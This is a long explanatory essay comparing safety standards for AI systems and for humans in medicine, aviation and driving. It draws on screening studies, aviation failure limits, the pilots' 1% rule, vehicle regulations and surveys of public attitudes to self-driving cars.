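# Should AI be held to a stricter safety standard than people in life-and-death decisions?

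## What counts as an error, a failsafe and a stricter standard

Machines now read medical scans, drive cars with nobody at the wheel and can land an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. People make fatal mistakes in the same work, and hospitals, airlines and road authorities have long experience of dealing with those mistakes. Whether a machine should meet a stricter safety standard than the person it assists or replaces is a question for engineers and regulators as much as for ethicists. Much of the disagreement starts because people mean different things by "safe" and "stricter".

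Breast cancer screening allows a direct comparison between AI and doctors. In Germany, two doctors separately read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a program called Transpara as a third reader for 15,356 women. The three readers together found 115 cancers. The program missed 13 of them, an average single doctor missed about 27, and the two doctors as a pair missed 10. The program did better than one doctor and about as well as two, since a gap of three cancers could easily be chance. Nobody knows how many cancers all three readers missed, because the study counted a woman as healthy if nobody recommended further tests.

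A reader can also make an error by raising a false alarm. The program flagged 1,223 women, of whom 102 had cancer; the average doctor flagged 887, of whom 88 did. Some misses are also more dangerous than others. Four of the program's 13 misses were triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type, while the nine invasive cancers that only the program detected were all of a lower-risk type.

### Errors and accidents

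The psychologist James Reason defined an error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal", as quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of engineering failures, defines an accident more narrowly, as an unplanned event that causes at least a specified level of loss. Most errors never cause an accident. In the German study, the second doctor reduced about 27 misses to 10, catching about 17 errors before they could delay anyone's treatment. Comparing a machine's raw errors with the accidents that remain after people have checked each other's work puts the machine at a disadvantage, because the two are different quantities.

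The number of errors counted depends on the length of the follow-up. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software on the stored scans of 115,973 British women and checked which of them had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The software had flagged 54.1% of those cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It had flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening found at the time.

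It is debatable whether the later cancers count as errors. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 46 women whose cancer appeared between two screenings. They judged that the original readers had plainly missed eight of the cancers, that 19 had left no visible sign, and that the other 19 fell somewhere between. On Reason's wording, all 46 are errors, because the plan was to find cancer and it failed. A reviewer who counts only the cancers a reader could have seen would find far fewer errors.

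### Failsafes and redundancy

A failsafe, broadly, is any device, rule or second person that keeps an error or breakdown from causing harm. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares definitions from carmaking, computing, nuclear power and spaceflight and finds that some contradict each other. In the most common usage, a fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a defined safe state, usually giving up its task. A fail-degraded system carries on at reduced performance, and a fail-operational one keeps working despite the fault.

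A train can fail safe in the narrow sense. Air pressure holds its brakes off, so if a pipe bursts, the pressure falls and the brakes come on, and a stopped train is usually harmless. An airliner at cruising height has no such safe state and must keep flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore told designers in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and to make sure the aircraft can still fly on and land. One method the circular lists is redundancy, which means having more than one component or person able to do the same job, so that one failure is survivable. Its examples are duplicate engines, hydraulic systems and flight controls, and it warns that a single technique is seldom enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced that circular, keeps the requirement that an aircraft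 survive any single failure.

Cars fall between trains and aircraft, because stopping is often safe for a car but can block an ambulance. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe an evening in June 2022 when more than half a dozen driverless taxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours. The city's fire department eventually reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, though none definitively led to an injury, according to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. The US rule for automated systems on ships, eCFR's *§ 62.30-1 Failsafe*, requires an evaluation of each system to find the state with the least critical consequence, rather than naming one safe state for all of them.

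Redundancy helps less when the duplicates tend to fail on the same occasions. An average doctor in the German study missed 23.5% of the known cancers. If two doctors' misses were unrelated, a pair would miss 23.5% of 23.5%, or about 6 of the 115. The actual pairs missed 10, and the number would be higher if all three readers missed any other cancers.

Doctors and software often miss the same cancers too. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in the second breast of women who had already had the disease. On the mammograms, only the software detected 66 of these cancers, and only the radiologists detected 38. Both missed 145, compared with about 85 if their misses had been unrelated. Neither can detect a tumour that does not show on a mammogram. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate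 safeguards at once. Doctors found those 145 cancers by other means, such as ultrasound or MRI.

Still, pairing a person with software may help more than pairing two of the same kind. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that the cancers software missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those people missed. They had only 26 cases.

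### Layered defences

Reason also devised the standard model in safety work of how safeguards combine. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a series of barriers between a hazard and a patient. Each barrier has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, which open and close at random. Harm follows when the holes in every slice line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes two kinds of hole: active failures, which are errors and violations by front-line workers, and latent failures, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design.

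The model belongs to what Reason called the system approach, as opposed to the person approach, which blames whoever was closest to the mishap. *It is time to talk about people* quotes his remark that "errors are to be expected, even in the best organizations." On this view, a standard for a doctor or a program makes little sense without considering what would catch their errors. A program that misses 13 of 115 cancers is much more dangerous as the only reader than as the third.

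But the picture can mislead. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it among models that treat an accident as a chain of events, and warns that a model's assumptions shape the results of any analysis that uses it. One of this model's assumptions is that holes open at random, which fits poorly with the 145 tumours that both software and radiologists missed.

A barrier can also do harm. In British breast screening, a panel of readers settles disagreements, a step called arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested software in place of the second reader on the records of 50,000 women, with 22 people arbitrating. The arbitrators rejected false alarms from the software, but they also rejected some of its correct warnings about cancers that doctors diagnosed only later.

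### Two ways of being stricter

People who call for stricter safety may want a lower outcome threshold or a heavier burden of evidence. The outcome threshold is the rate of harm that a decision-maker must stay below to be allowed to act. A heavier burden of evidence means more proof, before and after use begins, that the decision-maker stays below that rate. Engineers who write car-safety standards already use separate terms for the two. In the definitions that Koopman and Widen collect, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety case is the structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The word "unreasonable" implies a threshold, and the safety case has to meet the burden of evidence.

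An invented example shows the difference between the two. Suppose that doctors who carry out a procedure harm 10 patients in every 100,000, and a health authority is deciding on what terms a machine may do it instead. By a standard statistical rule, after *n* cases without any harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*.

| Terms for the machine | Harms permitted per 100,000 | Harm-free trial cases required | Highest rate the trial leaves open, per 100,000 |
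|---|---|---|---|
| More proof, same threshold | 10 | 30,000 | 10 |
| Lower threshold, little proof | 5 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Lower threshold and more proof | 5 | 60,000 | 5 |

Under the terms in the top row, the machine only has to be as safe as a doctor, but a doctor who treats 1,000 patients a year would need 30 years to provide the same proof. With the lower threshold and little proof, the machine must on paper be twice as safe as a doctor, but the trial cannot rule out a machine nearly 30 times as dangerous as a doctor.

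Real studies can mix the two demands, requiring a lot of evidence but setting a threshold below the doctor's own performance. Kelly and colleagues had an unusually large body of evidence, but their test for false alarms required only that the software be no more than 5% worse than the first human reader. The software passed by correctly clearing 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the human reader.

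### Compared with whom, and per what

A threshold based on human performance needs a human baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a machine passes. Transpara easily passes against the average German screening doctor, but it does not clearly pass against the pair of doctors German women actually get. The baseline could also be a careful, competent practitioner or the best one. An average over all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a machine could beat it and still drive worse than a sober adult.

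UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard and includes a model of that driver with which testers can compare a system. Thieme and colleagues doubt that this approach will work equally well everywhere, because the typical behaviour of highly trained nuclear plant operators is fairly simple to describe, whereas drivers differ with age, experience and country. They also object to "as safe as current systems" as a goal, because a new system could match the current average harm while causing fewer everyday accidents and risking a larger catastrophe. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise have made "positive risk balance", meaning less overall risk than human driving, their main safety claim, but Koopman and Widen note that it is hard to find human driving that is truly comparable with what robotaxis do.

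Safety figures also come in different units, which makes them hard to compare. The FAA uses the average probability of a failure per flight hour, Kelly and colleagues report cancers found per 1,000 women, and road-safety figures are often per mile. Converting between units requires assumptions that can largely determine the result. For example, a road with one death per 100 million miles would have one death per 3.3 million hours of driving if traffic averaged 30 miles an hour. At 60 miles an hour, it would have one per 1.7 million hours, even though the risk per mile is the same.

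The choice of denominator also matters within a single field. Transpara's 13 misses are 11% of the known cancers, but fewer than one per 1,000 women screened. The harms also differ, since a crash injures someone who was well, while a missed tumour delays treatment for someone already sick. The most useful comparisons give the person and the machine the same task on the same cases and count the same harm.

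### Three kinds of machine

"Machine" covers systems that fail in different ways. Rule-based automation, such as a conventional autopilot, follows instructions that engineers wrote, so an engineer can in principle trace a wrong action back to the instruction that caused it. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. Software that reads images, for example, learns the features of a tumour without relying on human-defined rules, as van Winkel and colleagues note. The makers of Transpara trained the version in the German study on more than 200,000 mammograms. Since no engineer wrote down what the program should look for, the evidence about it comes mainly from testing it.

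Such evidence holds only for a system's approved operating conditions, such as particular places, weather, patients or tasks. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran their software in the background at two London screening services, with alarm settings chosen using data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team changed the settings after about two weeks. A person usually keeps older technology within its limits, as a pilot does by refusing to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless vehicle has to keep itself within its limits.

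General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from very broad data and take on whatever task a user types in. One model may draft a letter and then answer a question about a drug dose, so a single error rate for it means little, and its makers cannot easily list its operating conditions in advance. Many products also combine kinds of system, for instance by adding hand-written limits to a learned one. An autopilot's good record is therefore weak evidence about software that reads mammograms, and even weaker evidence about a chatbot.

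### Four positions

People who think only results matter want humans and machines to meet the same outcome threshold. Others would allow machines fewer harms, require more proof from them, or both. Some argue on engineering grounds that failsafes are easier to build for machines than for people, which favours relying on machines where designers can build them. Others would keep a person in charge of life-and-death decisions, with the machine as adviser or backup.

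## What regulators ask of people and of machines

Regulators license pilots, drivers and doctors, and they approve aircraft, automated cars and medical software. If they hold machines to a stricter standard than people, the difference should appear in their rules. Aviation offers the closest comparison, because its regulators set one limit for the aircraft's systems and another for the pilot's health, and both work out to one in a billion.

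### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The limit for aircraft systems comes from rule 25.1309, which the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publish in very similar words. The European text, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, requires that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one.

The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be so improbable that it is not expected to happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type, which means a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about one in 10 million flight hours for a failure that could kill a small number of people and one in 100,000 for one that might injure passengers.

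British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde, in three steps:

1. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. They guessed that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of these accidents, and so allowed one accident per 10 million hours for all such failures together.
3. Checking every possible failure against a combined limit proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the limit.

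In figures, 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

None of the three inputs is a precise measurement. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from the European authorities that came before EASA, describes the figure of 100 as an arbitrary assumption. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service, and it says the number is not a goal for the accident rate. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a manufacturer cannot dismiss it by calculating a probability of 10⁻⁹.

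A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours. A particular failure with a probability exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time. If all 100 assumed failures were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine accidents.

No test programme lasts a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. That method does not work for mistakes in design or software. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance". This means writing down everything the system must do, checking that the list is complete and verifying that the design meets it. The worse the possible consequences, the more rigorous the process has to be. For software, the FAA therefore already largely requires evidence of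 careful work.

### The 1% rule for pilots

A pilot can also fail suddenly, for instance from a heart attack. At a 1984 workshop, British cardiologists and aviation specialists discussed which pilots with heart disease could safely fly. Their answer became known as the 1% rule, under which a professional pilot is unfit to fly if the chance of sudden incapacitation is above 1% a year. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* describes it as a common rule of thumb, and doctors now apply it to other illnesses.

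Evans (2009), in *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots*, sets out the reasoning. He was then head of aviation medicine at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1% yearly chance is a little over one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that incapacitation strikes at random and is dangerous only near the ground, in the first and last three minutes of a one-hour flight. Those six minutes are a tenth of the flight. It also assumes that the second pilot fails to take over safely once in 100 times. Multiplying the three gives the chance of a fatal accident per flight hour:

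10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The figure for the second pilot comes from a 1984 simulator study, in which one in 400 incapacitations near the ground ended in a crash. Doctors raised the rate to one in 100 because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

Evans also explains why one in a billion is the target. Regulators wanted no more than one fatal accident per 10 million flying hours from all causes. They allowed any single system a tenth of that risk, counting the pilots as one system. Most of the pilots' share had to cover pilot error, so regulators allowed a tenth of it for illness, or one fatal accident per billion hours.

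Aircraft and pilots have the same limit of one in a billion, but for aircraft it applies separately to each of 100 assumed failures, which adds up to one in 10 million. A pilot's limit covers every kind of sudden illness. On paper, then, a pilot at the medical limit may add only a hundredth of the risk allowed for all the aircraft's systems combined. This is the clearest case in aviation of a stricter outcome threshold for people than for machines.

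But the pilot's low figure depends heavily on having a second pilot as a failsafe. A pilot alone may become incapacitated once in a million hours, and Evans calculates that the second pilot and the short critical period together cut the risk of a crash by a factor of 1,000. Similar reasoning applies to redundant aircraft parts.

Much of the original arithmetic is out of date. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) repeated it at the FAA with newer figures in *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*.

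| Input or result | Original rule | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Typical flight | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Incapacitations per million hours, at 1% a year | 1 | 1.17 |
| Share of the flight that is critical | 10% | 3% |
| Chance that the second pilot fails to take over | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Fatal accidents per billion hours | 1 | 0.35 |

On the new figures, a pilot with a 2% yearly risk would still meet the target, at 0.7 accidents per billion hours. If the second pilot fails only once in 200 times, as a 2004 paper suggested, even a 5% risk would meet it. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas call the failure rate debatable and propose repeating the simulator study, because cockpit technology and crew training have changed so much since 1984.

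Countries also differ in how they use the rule. ICAO endorses it and European guidelines accept it. Canada allows a 2% risk, or 5% for a pilot who flies with a certified safety copilot. The FAA had not adopted it by 2023. The rule also assumes that a second pilot can always take over at cruising height. That would no longer be true on flights with only one pilot at the controls during cruise, which EASA has studied.

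Some conditions cannot be assessed with a percentage. Evans gives psychiatric illness as the main example and says that doctors still need to use judgment in many cases. Between medical examinations, pilots check themselves before each flight with a short list of questions about illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and eating.

### Pilot error

Pilots' mistakes are a larger danger than their illnesses, yet regulators set no numerical limit on them. EASA notes that even well-trained, healthy and alert crews make errors, and that crew performance and error were significant factors in most airliner accidents. The FAA says it does not consider putting numbers on crew errors feasible.

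Regulators deal with pilot error through training, licensing, procedures and cockpit design. EASA's rules require equipment to help the crew, as far as practicable, manage the mistakes that designers can reasonably expect. The requirement does not cover errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand, and designers may assume that the crew is acting in good faith.

Aircraft manufacturers can count on pilots to act correctly in their safety calculations. If the crew is supposed to shut down an engine when a warning light comes on, the FAA lets the manufacturer assume that they will, provided that the task is reasonable and does not require exceptional skill or strength. The manufacturer must also consider likely crew errors, but does not have to show that pilots' error rate on such a task is below a set limit.

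### Learned systems in the cockpit

Rule 25.1309 applies to any equipment on an airliner, including learned systems. It is hard to show that a learned system complies, because development assurance works by tracing a design back to written requirements, and there are none for the details that the system learns in training.

Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished deciding what to require of AI in aviation. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also extended its concept paper, which is guidance and not law,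 to advanced automation where the human user may be remote or absent.

The FAA set out its approach in *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). It plans to start with lower-risk uses and to treat systems that stop learning before they enter service differently from those that keep learning in use. The roadmap creates no certification rule. For now, a learned system that performs a critical function must meet the existing threshold, but manufacturers have no agreed way to prove that it does.

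### Driving tests and the competent, careful driver

A new driver needs to prove very little. In Britain, a learner passes a theory test and then drives for about 40 minutes with an examiner, who allows up to 15 minor faults but no serious or dangerous one. By the 3/*n* rule, 40 minutes without a serious fault cannot rule out a rate of one every 13 minutes. Examiners accept so little evidence partly because they already know a lot about people, including that someone who can handle a dozen junctions can probably handle the next one.

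Automated cars in Europe need approval before they go on sale. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the main rules. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a driver to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver. Both define unreasonable risk as risk higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Manufacturers have to document and test their systems to show that they avoid such a risk.

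Neither regulation requires perfection. Regulation 157 requires a car to avoid collisions only if they are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The EU regulation directs manufacturers to consider accident data, and gives as an example a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. That is about a third of the rate on the 30-mile-an-hour road in the earlier example.

The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Nolte and colleagues consider the Act the most consistent of the laws they reviewed. They note that the Act also treats breaking traffic rules and inconveniencing the public as harms, although it leaves the practical tests to later regulations.

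British law already holds human drivers to a standard worded almost identically. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, careless driving is driving that falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Civil courts apply an equally strict standard to beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of an experienced driver. The law therefore sets a similar threshold for machines and people, but a machine's maker has to meet it in advance, whereas a person usually has to answer for it only after a crash or a police stop.

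In practice, regulators still set a higher threshold for machines. Many people who sometimes drive tired or distracted keep their licences, but an automated car that matched the average driver would not meet the legal standard.

German law is less clear. One clause requires that an automated vehicle not endanger people significantly beyond the usual risk of local traffic. Another requires testing to show that it is safer than human-driven vehicles. A third requires the authorities to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out a danger to life. Nolte and colleagues argue that no vehicle could meet the third clause if officials took it literally. Human drivers face no such condition, since it would prevent anyone from driving.

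The double standard also depends on the country. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of getting approval before sale, as they must in Europe.

### Doctors and medical software

Doctors have to prove far more than drivers before they can work alone. They need a medical degree, examinations and years of supervised practice. Their licence then covers a wide range of work, and they usually don't need new approval from the state to start using a new technique. American rules for mammography are unusually specific. A doctor who reads the scans must have read at least 960 in the previous two years. Clinics must follow up suspicious findings, but the rules set no maximum number of missed cancers.

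English judges use a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) to decide whether a doctor was negligent when a patient comes to harm. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what he or she did, though since 1997 judges have been able to reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis. The test concerns conduct in one case, so a doctor can miss a tumour without being negligent.

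In the United States, medical software usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is as safe and effective as a device already legally on sale with the same intended use. Because the comparison is with an older device, a program can be cleared without outperforming a doctor. High-risk devices need full approval, which requires reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Neither route sets a general limit on errors like the one for aircraft.

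The FDA is stricter than a medical board in other ways. It clears software for a stated use, and a significant change usually requires a new clearance unless the FDA has agreed to a plan of changes in advance. A doctor's diagnostic skill can change over a career without comparable review. The maker must also report deaths and serious injuries that the software may have caused.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes much medical AI. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical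 devices, and to December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Europe's existing rules for medical devices apply in the meantime.

Utah has tried an approach closer to how hospitals treat junior doctors. In January 2026, the state began a pilot in which software from Doctronic can renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers only drugs that a patient is already taking and excludes those with a high risk of abuse. Under the launch terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software worked alone.

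Testing an AI on 250 prescription renewals is a modest burden of evidence, because even if none caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.2%. A trainee doctor might also start renewing prescriptions after a short period of close supervision, but would have years of medical education and a senior colleague to ask.

### Where the double standard lies

Regulators usually require more evidence for machines than for people. Aircraft makers have to analyse failures that have never happened, European carmakers have to document their safety case before sale, and medical software needs approval for each intended use. Utah's pilot programme is an exception, since it let software prescribe alone on much less evidence than a doctor has to provide.

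Outcome thresholds show no such consistent pattern. The medical limit for pilots is stricter than the combined limit for aircraft systems, and British law sets nearly the same standard for automated cars and human drivers. There is often no threshold for the everyday errors of pilots and doctors. A licence is evidence of training and competence, and a negligence trial examines one person's conduct, but neither measures a failure rate over many hours or many patients.

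The difference matters most when a machine takes over a person's task. If a pilot misjudges a landing, investigators may recommend better training or a clearer display. The same error by an automatic landing system counts as a system failure, and the manufacturer has to show that rule 25.1309 permits it.

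## The case for holding both to the same results

Passengers hurt in a bad landing are no better off if the pilot made the mistake than if an automatic system did. People who think only results matter conclude that a death caused by a machine is no worse than one caused by a person, so regulators should let a machine act once it causes less harm than whoever would otherwise do the work. Requiring the machine to be safer than that would leave the work to humans for longer, and more people would die in the meantime.

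This view compares the machine with the person or team it would replace, so the same program could pass in one place and fail in another. If missed cancers were the only measure, the German screening program Transpara would improve on a clinic with a single reader, but a clinic with two readers would have no clear reason to replace both.

### Compared with the alternative

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Death by AI* (2026), argues that journalists and researchers should ask whether a machine causes more harm than the alternative, but too often ask whether it ever causes harm. Someone shopping for a safe car compares a Honda Civic's record with those of other cars, rather than asking whether anyone has ever died in one. Bloom accepts that chatbots make medical mistakes, but he wants to see how they compare with doctors before anyone advises patients not to trust chatbots.

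Bloom blames two failures of reasoning: people give too much weight to vivid cases and are too attached to the way things are. To counter the second, he imagines a world in which taxis have always driven themselves and someone proposes human drivers instead. If the change would kill five more people a year in a city like San Francisco, its supporters would need to show substantial benefits. Bloom concludes that people who work to keep driverless taxis off the roads bear some responsibility for the deaths those taxis would have prevented.

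Bloom's thought experiment assumes that everyone knows about the five deaths. In his imaginary city, years of records would show how safe the driverless taxis were, and the uncertainty would be about human drivers rather than, as in the real world, about the new machine. His argument therefore supports requiring the same results from both better than it supports requiring the same evidence from both.

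Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that the double standard already causes deaths by slowing the adoption of safer machines. He describes a power cut in December 2025 that turned off traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treated the dark junctions as four-way stops, but some waited for remote staff to confirm they could proceed, and requests came in faster than the staff could answer. Videos of stranded taxis spread online. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers on an average day, and that those deaths rarely make the news.

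His example shows how unevenly people pay attention to risk, but it is weak evidence of which kind of driver is safer, because it compares one company's cars in one city with every driver in the country. Bloom's test would require measuring harm per mile, including harm other than crashes, such as a delayed ambulance.

Isaac Ben-Israel makes a more cautious case in The Jerusalem Post's *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*. He objects to demanding proof that AI is absolutely safe, because the people who would otherwise do the work get tired and angry and sometimes conceal their mistakes. But he wants limits on what AI systems can access, and ways to monitor them and intervene. These safeguards can differ from those for people even if both are held to the same results.

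### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US research organisation RAND estimated road deaths under two policies: allowing self-driving cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across the conditions they explored, waiting led to a similar number of long-term deaths at best, and more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

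Their model does not forecast how the technology will develop. As Kalra and Groves explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the user has to supply the assumptions:

- how fast total driving grows, and how much extra travel self-driving cars encourage
- how much safer human-driven cars become
- when self-driving cars arrive and how quickly they spread
- how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones

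The model then estimates yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020 at 10% safer than people, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, they go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and spread faster, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

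Waiting leads to more deaths in the model, partly because people keep driving in the meantime and partly because Kalra and Groves expected self-driving cars to improve as they drove more miles. A small test fleet would therefore improve more slowly than millions of cars in everyday use.

A simplified, invented example shows these two harms separately. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year and self-driving cars will take over half of all driving as soon as the law allows. Human drivers would cause 5,000 deaths a year in that half. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 500 of them, and cars that are 90% safer would prevent 4,500. If the country allows the cars now, they stay 10% safer for 10 years and then become 90% safer.

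| Policy | Lives saved, years 1–10 | Lives saved, years 11–15 | Lives saved, years 16–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the cars now | 5,000 | 22,500 | 22,500 | 50,000 |
| Wait for 90%, which test fleets reach in 10 years | 0 | 22,500 | 22,500 | 45,000 |
| Wait for 90%, which test fleets reach in 15 years | 0 | 0 | 22,500 | 22,500 |

If test fleets improve as fast as cars on sale, waiting leads to 5,000 additional deaths. If they need five more years, it leads to 27,500, of which 22,500 are due to slower learning.

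Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that self-driving cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but that judgment now looks less secure. By Waymo's own figures, which Slotkin cites, its cars have had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, over about 220 million miles. Americans drive about 15,000 times that distance every year. If the figures are accurate, a fairly small fleet can become very safe within its approved operating conditions, and a strict threshold may cause fewer deaths than RAND's larger estimates suggest.

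RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a robotics company he had co-founded, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. It said neither he nor the companies had influenced the report, which had gone through peer review.

### Are stricter demands a bias?

Slotkin and Bloom both attribute the demand for safer machines largely to faulty reasoning. Psychologists have tested several versions of that claim.

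In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster, for example to predict how well students would do. Participants earned more if the forecasts they picked were accurate. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

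Dietvorst and colleagues' follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), found in three studies that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Some of the aversion may therefore come from a lack of control, which passengers in a driverless taxi also experience.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept different levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. One group considered human-driven cars and the other self-driving cars. For the same share of each group to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars.

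*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a similar result. For deaths, the average ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 and 2.4. In a further test, 120 South Koreans were asked about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk about as acceptable as another group found the risk of an ordinary taxi, but they were more afraid of it.

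The South Korean survey also gives regulators a reason not to use such answers as thresholds. Half the respondents would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about one person in 100,000 a year. The actual rate was 8.5, so that standard would make ordinary cars illegal. Liu and colleagues caution that their samples were unrepresentative and that many people struggle to judge very small probabilities.

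Overconfidence is another possible explanation. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would get in. Some answered about a self-driving car and others about a human driver. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey of 896 people, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

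A third study, with 1,925 people recruited online, tested whether correcting the overconfidence would reduce the safety people demand. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. This group ranked their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and demanded less safety from human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change.

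That result counts against Slotkin's explanation, which attributes the double standard largely to drivers' inflated opinion of themselves. If overconfidence were the main cause, correcting it should have made people more willing to accept self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues conclude that people's opinion of their own driving may have little causal effect on what they demand of the cars.

Distrust may explain more than fear does about why people accept less risk from AI. In two experiments, Liu and colleagues told 565 students in China and South Korea about a taxi exactly as safe as the average driver. Students trusted the taxi less if it drove itself, and this lower trust, not greater fear, statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of the risk. They may have doubted that the taxi was as safe as the researchers said. If so, they wanted more evidence, which can be reasonable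 for a new technology even if a machine's errors are no worse than a person's.

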